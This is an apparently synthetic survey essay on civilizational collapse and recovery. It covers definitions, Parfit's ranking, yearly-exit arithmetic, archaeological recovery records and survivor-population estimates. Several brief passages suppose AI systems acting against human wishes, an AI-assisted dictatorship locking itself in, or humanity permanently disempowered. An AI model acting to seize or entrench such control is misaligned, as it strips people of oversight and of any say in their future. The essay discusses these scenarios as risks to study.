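# Recovery from civilizational collapse, and whether an AI-driven collapse would be harder to reverse

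## What do collapse, recovery and irreversibility mean?

Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and population that a society depends on. The western Roman Empire, the Indus Valley civilization and the Maya cities of the southern lowlands all went through something of the kind, and archaeologists have argued for generations about why. More recently, some philosophers and risk researchers have asked whether the whole world could collapse at once, and whether the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the question of rebuilding. Unlike a nuclear war, which ends after doing its damage, a government armed with AI, or AI systems acting against human wishes, might still be in charge after the disaster and might block any attempt to undo it. Comparing such a disaster with a war or a plague requires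 clear definitions of collapse and recovery.

### Regional and global collapse

The best-known definition of collapse comes from archaeology. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, treats collapse as a political process and says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how many distinct parts and roles a society has and how much organisation holds them together. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists the signs of collapse that researchers look for, including the loss or severe decline of specialised trades, elite direction of economic life, the rule of law, monuments and literature, and a single government over a wide territory.

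Tainter defines two of these words strictly. "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or had been climbing towards it, for more than one or two generations. This excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he treats as a failed attempt at empire-building. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls anything slower or milder weakness or decline. The definition does not include population, so a society could lose its complexity without mass death and still count as collapsed. Tainter observes, however, that population usually falls fast as well, as either a cause or a consequence, and sometimes drops to where it stood centuries or even millennia earlier.

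In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. He does not require that everybody die, because that would exclude most of the cases people recognise as collapses. He also excludes Ireland's population loss in the famine of 1846–1851 and the American downturn of 2008 as too temporary. His definition and Tainter's mostly cover the same events. However, a plague that killed half a country but left its courts, taxes and workshops running would be a collapse for Diamond, provided the population stayed low, but not for Tainter, whose definition leaves out population. Tainter also sets no minimum duration, so he could count a state that fell apart and reassembled itself within twenty years, which Diamond might exclude as too temporary.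 Diamond's time condition is more useful for studying recovery, since a breakdown that is reversed within a few years hardly raises the question.

Every case in either book is regional. When the Maya cities of the southern lowlands emptied, Maya cities elsewhere remained inhabited. The reference entry *Civilizational collapse* on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, keeps Diamond's wording but replaces "considerable area" with "essentially the entire world", a scale no collapse has ever reached.

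Tainter argues that past collapses happened in power vacuums, where no strong neighbour stood ready to move in. Today complex states fill the globe, so a failing country will be absorbed by a neighbour, propped up by a powerful ally or a lender, or forced to pay whatever its own survival costs. He concludes, "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global." His claim about failing countries looks too strong, since Somalia's central government fell in 1991 and no neighbour annexed the country. His conclusion that collapse would be global is harder to dismiss, because states that depend on one another for food, fuel and parts could well collapse together, leaving nobody outside the disaster to help.

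### What counts as recovery

Recovery is the vaguer word. It can mean that the population returns to some earlier size, that people again make steel, electricity and fertiliser on an industrial scale, or that humanity's long-term prospects are as good as they were before the disaster, whatever the world looks like in the meantime.

Suppose a pandemic and the famines after it cut the world's population from eight billion to 500 million. The survivors farm with oxen and hand tools, and their numbers grow by half a percent a year. At that rate the population doubles to a billion in about 139 years, which roughly matches the world's population in 1800. Its technology is still behind that of 1800, when Britain already had steam engines. Its long-term prospects may also be worse than they were in 1800. If the easily reached coal is gone, or a ruling priesthood has burned the engineering books,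 humanity may never advance beyond a billion farmers.

The example stops at a billion because eight billion people probably could not eat without factory-made nitrogen fertiliser, so a return to today's population would also require a good deal of industry. A world of one billion, however, could have all of today's technology. Industry doesn't guarantee good prospects, since a tyranny can be industrialised too. Nor would people have to rebuild the old world to have good prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of the ways AI could end or cripple civilization, that recovery "need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies", so long as people keep or can restore the capacity for a viable future.

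The philosopher Derek Parfit shows why these distinctions matter in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thinks most people see a bigger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he considers the gap between the wars "very much greater". Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so a war that killed everyone would destroy nearly all of civilization's possible history. If that history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

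But the war that kills 99% destroys the rest of the day too, if the survivors never rebuild. Parfit takes it for granted that they would. The dependence is easy to write down. Let *V* be the value that humanity's long future can be expected to have if peace holds, *D* the loss from the deaths in the first war, and *p* the chance that the survivors regain that future, relative to the chance they would have had in peace. The step from peace to the first war then costs *D* + (1 − *p*)*V*. The step from the first war to the second costs about *pV*, leaving aside the deaths of the last 1%. The second step is the larger one only if

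*p* > 1/2 + *D*/(2*V*).

With a billion years at stake, *V* is much larger than *D*, so the condition is that recovery is more likely than not. If the chance of recovery were one in ten, most people's ranking would be right rather than Parfit's, even by his own standard of value.

The size of *V* is also disputed. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works through a model in which every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction and every century survived has the same value. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries, far fewer than ten million. If the deaths of 99% of humanity weigh about as much as one whole century of human life, Parfit's ranking then holds only if the chance of recovery is above 62.5%. People who believe in both a high present risk and an enormous expected future have to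 hold that the risk will soon drop to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad considers poorly supported.

Others reject Parfit's ranking on moral grounds. Parfit expected support from classical utilitarians, who add up happiness, and from people who care most about the highest achievements in science, art and justice, because both groups think most of what they value lies in the future. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of definitions, that some other moral views don't support the ranking. People who think an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for particular people may see no great loss in future people never existing. People who give relief of suffering strong priority over happiness may even welcome an early end to humanity. Greaves adds that people with these views would probably still regard a worldwide totalitarian takeover as among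 the worst catastrophes.

### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

That last case and extinction both fall under the standard term "existential risk", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2013 wording, which Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the event in which this happens, and it can happen with billions of people still alive.

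In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three kinds by what becomes permanent. In extinction, no people remain. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain advanced civilization. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes a catastrophe that wrecks the environment so badly that nobody can build civilization again. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization remains intact "but locked into a terrible form". Ord says a small group may force this world on everyone else, people may all dislike it but be unable to coordinate a way out, or they may mistakenly want it.

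Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Greaves includes a climate disaster that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. The future would be much smaller, but civilization would not be in ruins and the result is not obviously a dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all real influence over where civilization is going, possibly while living in comfort. To classify that case under Ord's scheme, one must first answer the moral question of whether comfortable people with no say in their future have lost their potential.

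Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, is very likely to persist for a very long time. It is called value lock-in when the feature is the aims or moral views that steer a society. Lock-in of either kind can be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be. The worry about AI is that it could give a bad regime the means to make itself permanent.

The definition includes "very likely" because nobody can observe permanence. Greaves imagines the day after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact deprives humanity of most of its future, nobody alive that day can be sure that one has occurred, because the regime might fall the next year. Greaves therefore favours a definition based on expected value, meaning value weighted by probability. An event qualifies if it removes a large fraction of the expected value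 of humanity's future, where "large" might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

It also matters whose probabilities are used. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to secure itself permanently, but only its inner circle knows this, so the resistance reasonably keeps hoping. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that if the public later learned the truth, it would be discovering that catastrophe rather than suffering a new one. A state of the world can therefore be much harder to reverse than it looks to the people in it, and presumably it can also be easier.

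### Reversibility as a yearly chance

A little arithmetic can make "very likely" and "very long" more precise. The yearly chance of exit, *h*, is the probability that a given state of the world, such as a dictatorship or a dark age, ends in any one year. If *h* stays the same, the chance that the state lasts *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. For small *h*, this is very nearly e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. Such states last 1/*h* years on average, and half of them have ended after about 0.693/*h* years.

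If *h* = 0.5%, half of such states end within about 139 years, and about one in 150 lasts more than a thousand years. This might well feel hopeless to the people living in one, since someone who lived under such a regime for sixty years would have only about a one in four chance of seeing it fall, but it would be brief compared with Parfit's billion years.

For a state to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of ending would have to be 0.693 divided by a million, or about 0.00007%, some seven thousand times smaller than in the first case. That is about one in 1.4 million a year for all causes combined, including a revolt, a succession crisis, a technical failure and a change of heart at the top. A claim that a regime could last for millions of years is a claim that its risk is about this low, and evidence that it would be very hard to overthrow within a lifetime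 falls far short of supporting such a claim.

A collapse might end in recovery or in the extinction of the remaining people. If the yearly chance is *a* for recovery and *b* for extinction, then *h* is their sum, and recovery comes first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 0.1% and *b* at 0.01%, the survivors have about a 91% chance of recovering, after an average wait of roughly 900 years. The ratio of *a* to *b* can matter more than how soon the collapse ends, because even a ten-thousand-year dark age would take up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion years. Speed matters more under a cruel dictatorship, because the wait is itself part of the harm.

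The weak point of these calculations is the constant *h*, which implies that a regime is as likely to fall in its five-hundredth year as in its first. Roman discusses a rival rule of thumb, Lindy's law, which says that the longer something that does not wear out has lasted, the longer it can expect to last. Uncertainty about *h* has a similar effect. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to have a 0.5% or a 0.00007% yearly chance of exit, as in the two cases above. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 50%, whereas putting the average of the two rates into the formula wrongly gives 8%. If the regime does reach its thousandth year, the odds that it is the durable kind will have risen from even to about 150 to 1.

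## How did past societies recover from collapse?

Any estimate of the yearly chance of recovering from a collapse has to start with past collapses. Written records tend to become scarce just when they would be most useful, so much of the evidence comes from charcoal, river mud, peat and Greenland ice.

### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for population declines in 16 regions on six continents, going back 30,000 years. There are no population counts for most of that time, so they used radiocarbon dates from charcoal, seeds and bones, which larger populations should leave behind in larger quantities. For each region, they converted each date into a spread of possible calendar years and added the spreads together. They first pooled dates from the same site that lay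 within 50 radiocarbon years of one another, so that heavily excavated sites would not inflate the population estimate. The resulting curve tracks relative change in population, with some noise from the calibration of the dates.

They then fitted a model of steady exponential growth to each region and simulated it a thousand times to see how much the curve would vary by chance. They counted a downturn wherever the real curve fell below the 90% band of the simulations. Excluding those of ten years or less, they found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Forty-seven ended within 50 years, and 29 lasted more than 500.

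These lengths don't fit a constant yearly chance of exit. A median of 98 years implies a chance of about 0.7% a year. At that rate, about 46 of the 154 downturns should have ended within 50 years, and almost exactly that many did. But only four or five should have lasted beyond 500 years, and 29 did. This suggests that some downturns were much harder to escape than others, and that a population five centuries into one had worse prospects of recovery than the median implies.

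Riris and colleagues score each downturn twice. Let *b* be the height of the curve at the start, *x* its lowest point and *e* its height at the end. Then

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1.

Resistance is 1 if the population lost nothing and 0 if it vanished. Resilience is 1 if it returned to its starting level and 0 if it stayed at the bottom. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90 scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. The median resilience was 0.64. A population with that score that ended below its starting level had regained about 78% of what it lost. In about a third of the downturns, the population fell by more than half.

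The resilience score uses absolute differences from the starting population, so after the same decline, a population that began at 100 gets the same score whether it ends at 90 or 110. A population that overshoots its starting level by more than it lost scores below zero. The Central China Plains, the Caribbean and Korea had significantly low resilience scores, although Riris and colleagues interpret the negative scores there as unusually fast recoveries.

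Riris and colleagues' main finding is that frequent downturns went with smaller losses (resistance) and fuller recoveries (resilience). Frequency was the only factor left after their selection procedure, which also tested the cause and speed of the downturn. It accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than people who mixed farming with foraging. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned from each crisis and passed on knowledge of the land and stronger ties with neighbouring groups.

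The way the study measures frequency weakens this result. It divides a downturn's running number within its region by the length of that downturn, so a region's fourth downturn counts as 100 per thousand years if it lasted 40 years, and as ten if it lasted 400. Short downturns therefore score as frequent, whatever the gaps between them, and they are probably shallow too. In the Cape region of South Africa, for example, there were 17 downturns in 9,950 years, which is fewer than two per thousand years, yet the median frequency there is 2.41 on a logarithmic scale, or at least 11 per thousand years. Some of the correlation may come from this calculation, so it is weak evidence that practice makes societies better at recovering.

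The median downturn length of 98 years measures how long a population stayed unusually low. Full recovery usually took longer, and in most cases nobody knows how much longer. The paper counts a downturn as over once the curve is back inside the band of chance variation, and in 133 of the 154 cases (86%) the population was still below its earlier level at that point. Often another downturn began before the population regained that level. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, treats the lengths as recovery times, which makes recovery look faster than the data allow.

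### How long complex societies took to build

Collapse destroys social complexity, in Tainter's sense, as well as population. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2022) estimates how long societies took to build up that complexity. It uses data from Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies in 35 regions, century by century. Seshat's measures of social scale, layers of administration, writing and money are so closely correlated that a single number captures 77% of their variation.

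Regions became complex at very different dates, so Wand and Hoyer shifted each region's complexity series until they all crossed the same threshold at year zero. Latium, the region around Rome, crossed it in 500 BCE. A single S-shaped curve then fits 23 regions fairly well, and the climb from the low plateau to the high one takes about 2,500 years. That figure depends on where the plateaus are taken to begin, and a looser choice gives about 4,000. When Wand and Hoyer timed each region separately, the median was 2,100 years.

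The 2,500 years are how long societies took to become complex the first time. Recovery is likely to be faster, because people who have lost their government usually still have crops, livestock and metal tools. However, the sample leans towards success. Wand and Hoyer dropped 12 regions that never crossed the threshold, including every region in Oceania and Australia. All 23 remaining regions had crises in which complexity fell sharply and later recovered, but a region whose first state fell for good would probably not have been in the sample. Wand and Hoyer point out that the 12 dropped regions have much shorter records, about six centuries on average compared with nearly six thousand years, and might have followed the same curve given time.

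No region completed its growth under one continuous set of institutions. Periods of institutional continuity around the threshold averaged only about 500 years, and in most regions part of the growth came from outside, through conquest or influence.

### Greece after the Bronze Age

Fire destroyed the palaces at Mycenae, Tiryns and Pylos shortly after 1200 BCE, and much of the eastern Mediterranean's trading world collapsed too. A long drought, famine, earthquakes and raiders from the sea all seem to have contributed. The palace clerks had kept their accounts in Linear B, a script with nearly ninety syllable signs, on clay tablets that survive because the fires baked them. Archaeologists have found almost no writing from Greece for roughly the next four centuries.

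When writing returned to Greece in the eighth century BCE, it appeared on objects such as wine jugs and drinking cups, in a new script. The Greeks had borrowed the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who lived on the coast of what is now Lebanon, and used some of its consonant letters for vowels. Only a small group of palace clerks had ever used the old script, Linear B, so nobody had a reason to teach it once the palaces were gone. It remained unreadable until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

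The Phoenician cities had come through the twelfth century BCE in much better shape than Greece. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, found a sustained rise in lead pollution from about 1000 BCE, when the Phoenicians were expanding into the western Mediterranean. The Greeks regained writing because the Phoenicians had kept it, but they never regained the palaces. They lived in small city-states instead, and by the standard of restoring the old society they had not recovered.

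### The western Roman Empire and Britain

Lead is useful evidence for Rome too, because Roman silver came largely from lead ore. Smelting the ore released lead into the air, and a little of it fell on Greenland with the snow. McConnell and colleagues continuously melted 423 metres of ice core and took more than 21,000 lead measurements, dated to within a year or two. A model of the winds indicated that most of the lead came from Europe.

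Lead emissions were nearly four times as high in the Roman Empire's first two centuries as in the last decades of the Republic. They began to fall with the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, which broke out in 165 CE. They reached their lowest level during the wars and plague of the third century and had their first major recovery only around 750, when miners were again at work at Melle in France and in Derbyshire. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compiles records showing that emissions did not return to early Roman levels until about 1200. By this measure, recovery took about a thousand years from the plague, or a little over 700 from 476, the usual date for the fall of Rome, when the last emperor in Italy was deposed.

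Lead levels reflect silver mining, though, and only loosely the whole economy. Part of the drop must reflect the Empire's switch to gold and copper coinage in the late third and early fourth centuries, which reduced its need for new silver. The Greenland site is also two to three times as sensitive to smelting in the far north of Spain as in the south, and up to five times as sensitive to smelting east of the Rhine, so a move from one mining district to another could look like an economic boom or bust. Delile and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the lead isotopes in 19 European peat records with those of known ores. Their index of mining falls by a third between the late Roman period and the early Middle Ages, then more than doubles by the High Middle Ages (1000–1300). The broad pattern seems sound, though the depth of the trough is uncertain.

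Britain's economy declined unevenly after Roman rule. Coins stopped arriving in quantity soon after 400, the large potteries closed within a generation or so, and coins were not struck in England again until the seventh century. But *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern for metals in a sediment core from an old river channel beside a Roman town in Yorkshire. Archaeology's *Britain's Economy Remained Surprisingly Robust After Roman Collapse* reports that smelting did not drop when the Romans left, and that iron and lead production if anything grew until the middle of the sixth century. Krakowka's *Ore mining continued in post-Roman Aldborough* adds that iron pollution then fell sharply, possibly because of the Justinianic plague, and recovered early in the seventh century.

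The early part of the core is poorly dated. Loveluck and colleagues had four radiocarbon dates and two luminescence dates, which measure when sediment last saw daylight, and they had to exclude some of these as outliers. One outlier lies at a depth of 1.02 metres, almost exactly where their model places the early sixth century. The mud also built up slowly, with about nine and a half centimetres covering the time from 345 to the early sixth century. The team sampled in two-centimetre slices, so only about three slices cover the whole fifth century. Their case is stronger after 1100, where the pollution matches documented booms and slumps. Still, it makes sense that iron would do better than silver, because farmers need ploughs and knives under any government, whereas most of the demand for silver came from a state that minted coins and paid soldiers.

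### The Black Death and Hiroshima

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed between a third and 60% of the population, depending on the estimate. Swedish farmers abandoned land on a large scale, and *Recovery from multi‐millennial natural coastal hypoxia in the Stockholm Archipelago, Baltic Sea* dates the recovery of Europe's population to about 1500. Lead pollution in Arctic ice stayed low for about a century. The length of the decline surprised Joseph McConnell at first, but he reasoned that a population cut in half might need four or five generations to grow back (*What Arctic ice can tell us about plagues, climate and conflict*, Eye on the Arctic, 2019). Plague also kept returning. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues compared 13 Arctic ice cores (*Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, 2019). They date the pandemic from 1348 to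 about 1700 and find that lead rose steeply only near its end.

Some places did much better than the continent as a whole. Yorkshire's lead industry slumped around 1345–1355, but Loveluck and colleagues note that documents record a new boom from the 1370s to 1395. Governments, courts and workshops had mostly kept going, and technology advanced while the population was still low, with Gutenberg printing in Mainz by the 1450s. The Black Death was a collapse by Diamond's definition but hardly by Tainter's. Europe took a century and a half to regain its population but lost little knowledge, whereas Greece lost writing and regained it only by borrowing an alphabet.

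Hiroshima shows how quickly a ruined city can recover when the country around it still functions. The city had about 344,000 people in 1940, and a count in November 1945 found about 137,000. Trams were running again on one stretch of line three days after the bomb, and by 1955 the population had passed its 1940 level. Japan's output per head returned to its pre-war level at around the same time. The country still had its engineers, schools and civil service, and the United States sent roughly two billion dollars' worth of food, fuel and materials during the occupation. Ten years is probably close to the fastest recovery in history from destruction on this scale, and it depended on skilled people, working institutions and outside aid that a global collapse would take away.

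### Did ordinary people gain?

Calling the return of states and cities "recovery" assumes that people wanted them back. Luke Kemp, who studies global risk at Cambridge, challenges this assumption in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that early states and empires taxed farmers heavily, conscripted them, enslaved many others, and gave little in return. When such a state fell, the people at the bottom often escaped its taxes and debts. Kemp cites skeletons that were taller and healthier after several collapses, including those of the Bronze Age, and argues that founding an empire usually involved more bloodshed than its end. Elites wrote the surviving accounts, which reflect their view of collapse.

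Taller skeletons from after Rome's collapse are weak evidence that people's lives improved. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) finds that Romans became shorter as the population grew and taller as it shrank. Heights fell even though diets improved, which the paper attributes to disease spreading more easily in a crowded empire with busy trade routes. On that reading, people grew taller after Rome because there were fewer of them, living further apart. Averages among survivors also leave out the dead. English labourers earned much more in 1400 than in 1340, mainly because so many other labourers had died of plague.

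Kemp concedes that the fall of the western Empire was bad for many of its people, since whole regions had specialised in one product and relied on trade for the rest. He doesn't think a collapse today would be liberating either, because nuclear weapons exist and nearly everyone depends on a single world economy. But his argument affects how to interpret the long gaps in the record. If farmers were better off without a palace, four centuries without palaces may partly reflect choice, in which case palaces were easier to rebuild than the length of the gap suggests.

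Other scholars doubt that many of these events were collapses. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), which Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited as a reply to Diamond, argues that societies such as the Maya and the people of Rapa Nui changed form and carried on. The book includes portraits of living descendants to show this continuity. Accounts that end with abandoned temples leave out the millions of Maya alive today.

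The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote that ancient states and civilizations do not collapse at all, if collapse means their complete end. Cline (2024) disagrees in *Resilience and Rebirth*, arguing that the Mycenaeans and the Hittites did end this way, even though small Neo-Hittite states survived and some things in Greece continued into the next period. Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. A people can keep its language, gods and farming methods while losing its cities and its script, and Tainter's definition still counts that as a collapse. Such continuity also helps explain recovery. Greeks could adopt a foreign alphabet in the eighth century BCE because there were still Greek-speaking communities, with harbours and customers, that had a use for it.

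### What does not carry over to a global collapse

Most of these societies had help from outside. The Phoenicians gave Greece an alphabet, and the United States supplied Japan with fuel. Two of the regions in Wand and Hoyer's data, the Kachi Plain in what is now Pakistan and the middle Yellow River valley, built states early, with no more advanced neighbour to learn from. They were also the only two that took more than 4,000 years to go from low to high social complexity, about twice the median. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since Egypt also had no such neighbour and developed faster, but they fit the pattern. In a modern example from Jehn, China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in fifty years by using technology that other countries had already developed. He argues that this shortcut would not be available after a worldwide collapse.

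Even a disaster that reached every continent could spare some countries the worst, and these might help the others recover, as the Phoenicians helped Greece. How much they could help depends on how closely the countries' fortunes are linked. Past disasters mostly struck different regions at different times. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* reports that lead pollution in East Asia rose after 1150, fell around 1375 as the Yuan dynasty ended, and showed no clear sign of an industrial revolution until the second half of the twentieth century. But the fall around 1375 came within a few decades of Europe's slump after the Black Death. So even in the fourteenth century, when goods crossed Eurasia by camel and sailing ship, both ends of the continent could be in trouble at once.

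Survivors of past collapses also knew how to feed themselves. Jehn estimates that 50–80% of people worked in farming before industrialisation. Today about a quarter of the world's workers do, and only 1–2% in Britain and the United States, where farmers depend on diesel, purchased seed and factory-made fertiliser. A Yorkshire farmer in 420 no longer lived under Roman rule or had a supply of coins, but he still had his oxen and seed corn and knew how to farm with them.

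## Would enough people survive, and would the population grow back?

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in a study for the Forethought Foundation, concluded that a severe collapse would probably not lead directly to extinction, meaning within about a generation and without a second catastrophe. She considered a collapse in which nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems fail together for more than six months, along with its governments. A large part of her reason is that one to two billion people still live by farming small plots.

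### Three catastrophes

In Rodriguez's mildest case, a pandemic kills half of humanity and leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact. She doubts that industry would fail everywhere with four billion people left to run it. If it did, she expects survivors to fight over the remaining food until perhaps 10–100 million were left. She calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely" because even if only a tenth of subsistence farmers kept their land and tools, more than 50 million people could carry on much as before.

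One commenter on her post thought this was far too pessimistic, arguing that half the people would need half the food, crops would already be in the fields, and the world has about a billion cattle. A commenter from ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters, replied that in a pandemic this deadly, workers would probably stay at home and industry would stop.

The second case is a nuclear war that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and darkens the sky. Temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5–10°C in the Southern, so farming probably continues in places such as New Zealand and Australia. Rodriguez expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting. She expects the cold to last ten years at most and considers extinction "very unlikely".

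In the third case, a war with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000. Droughts, storms and disease then cut the number to tens of thousands. She considers extinction only "fairly unlikely" here and puts the risk 10–20% higher than in the second case, presumably meaning percentage points. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even with no damage to infrastructure or climate.

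Leftover supplies would give survivors without farming skills time to learn them. Rodriguez estimated in 2020 that supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would last at least fifty years if they didn't spoil, so spoilage would be the limit. But in a podcast interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that if half the population died, grain would last only a week or two.

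The earlier estimate looks closer. World grain stocks are roughly 800 million tonnes, and a person needs about 0.6 kilograms a day for 2,100 calories. Four billion people would eat 2.4 million tonnes a day and finish the stocks in about eleven months. But roughly half of the grain is in China, and without shipping it couldn't reach people in Cairo.

### Why scattered survivors are hard to wipe out

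Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth is 100–1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. One of her examples is the roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600–800 years ago. Their numbers grew quickly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases. The 100–1,000 minimum accounts only for genetic diversity. A group of 500 people could be genetically diverse enough and still starve after two bad harvests, and small isolated groups also tend to lose skills, which is why her tipping point is much higher than her minimum.

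Her main argument is that survivors would be spread across many places, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. If there are *n* groups and each has the same independent chance *q* of dying out, the chance that all of them do is *q*^*n*. Suppose the 800,000 survivors of her worst case live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99^800, or about one in 3,100. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% risk, it is 45%. But she thinks groups that large would each face at most a 90% risk, which lowers the chance of extinction to at most about one in 4,600.

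These results depend heavily on *q*, which nobody knows. Suppose someone is 90% sure that each of the 800 groups has a 99% chance of dying out, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the figure is 99.9%. The overall chance of extinction is then about 4.5%, more than a hundred times higher than if the 99% figure were certain, and nearly all of it comes from the 99.9% case.

The groups' fates would not be fully independent either. Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between them makes her calculation too optimistic. A contaminated well or a local drought would affect only a few groups, but a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree. If there is a 3% chance of something that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 3% however many groups there are. She worries most that all the survivors might live in one region, such as part of Australia, where a single disaster could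 reach them all.

Rodriguez calls the study a first step. She reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could feed themselves after the mildest catastrophe, but only about three on the questions specific to the worst one. David Denkenberger, ALLFED's director and one of the experts she cites, commented that he did not expect extinction after even an extreme loss of sunlight but did not consider the probability negligible. Her conclusions about the first two cases seem robust because they would hold even if her figures were far off, but her conclusion about the third is an informed guess.

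### How long regrowth would take

If 10 million people survive and their numbers grow at a steady yearly rate *g*, they will reach eight billion after ln(800)/ln(1 + *g*) years. The table's middle column gives roughly how many children per woman would have to reach adulthood, assuming that a generation lasts 30 years and that 2.05 children per woman keep a population constant.

| Yearly growth | Surviving children per woman | Years from 10 million to 8 billion |
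|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 6,690 |
| 0.5% | 2.4 | 1,340 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 670 |
| 2.2% | 3.9 | 310 |

If the population grows by 1% a year, regrowth takes about as long as has passed since the Black Death, and at 0.1% it takes longer than has passed since the first cities. The fastest rate is the world's peak growth rate, reached in the 1960s.

In the interview, Rodriguez said that a population cut by 90% would recover in about 100 years at that peak rate and in about 240 years at the rate of early farming societies. The second figure implies growth of nearly 1% a year. In *Population After a Catastrophe*, Stan Pinsent, a researcher at the charity evaluator CEARCH, uses the actual growth rate between 1000 and 1500, which was about 0.1% a year. At that rate, recovery from a 90% loss would take 2,300 years. To grow at 1%, farmers would have to keep far more of their children alive than medieval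 farmers did, which they might do if they remembered to boil water and wash their hands.

### Growth is not automatic

Every row of the table requires women to have more than two surviving children on average, and about two-thirds of people now live in countries where they have fewer. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, work out what would happen if this continued. The essay later became the chapter *Depopulation and Longtermism* in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They take the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and assume that every country then settles at the American fertility rate of 2020, 1.66 children per woman. Births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 20 million by 2345, and halve in the following century. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

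Geruso and Spears argue that nothing pulls fertility back towards two children per woman, because couples choose the size of their own family and nobody chooses the world average. In 27 countries with good records, lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950, and it has not risen above two again in any of them. This is strong evidence about industrial societies at peace, but much weaker evidence about what people would do after losing pharmacies, pensions and schools.

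The chapter also gives three reasons why technical progress depends on the number of people:

- A larger population can support more specialists, such as the molecular biologists who developed mRNA vaccines.
- Ideas can be used by everyone once somebody has them, so more people means more ideas for each person to use.
- Some costs are the same however many people share them. Ten billion people could raise more money to deflect an asteroid with a 0.1% tax than ten million equally rich people could with a 50% tax.

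These are good reasons to expect slower progress in a world with fewer people, but they do not show that progress would stop. Industrialisation began when there were fewer than a billion people, and telephones and electric light existed by 1900, when there were 1.6 billion. Progress would be much harder in a world of ten million, particularly for products such as computer chips that need thousands of kinds of specialist.

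### Three models of what happens after a shock

Parfit's view that the death of the last 1% of people would be worse than the death of the first 99% depends on the population growing back. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023; final version also in *Essays on Longtermism*) tests this assumption against three models of how people decide to have children.

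In the Malthusian model, land and other natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have more children until the population is back at its limit. In the social model, norms about family size determine fertility. If half of humanity dies and the survivors' norms stay the same, the population remains half as large as it would have been. In the third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents can afford more children but lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that a population partly recovers from losses below 13%, while larger losses grow over time. They caution against relying on these figures.

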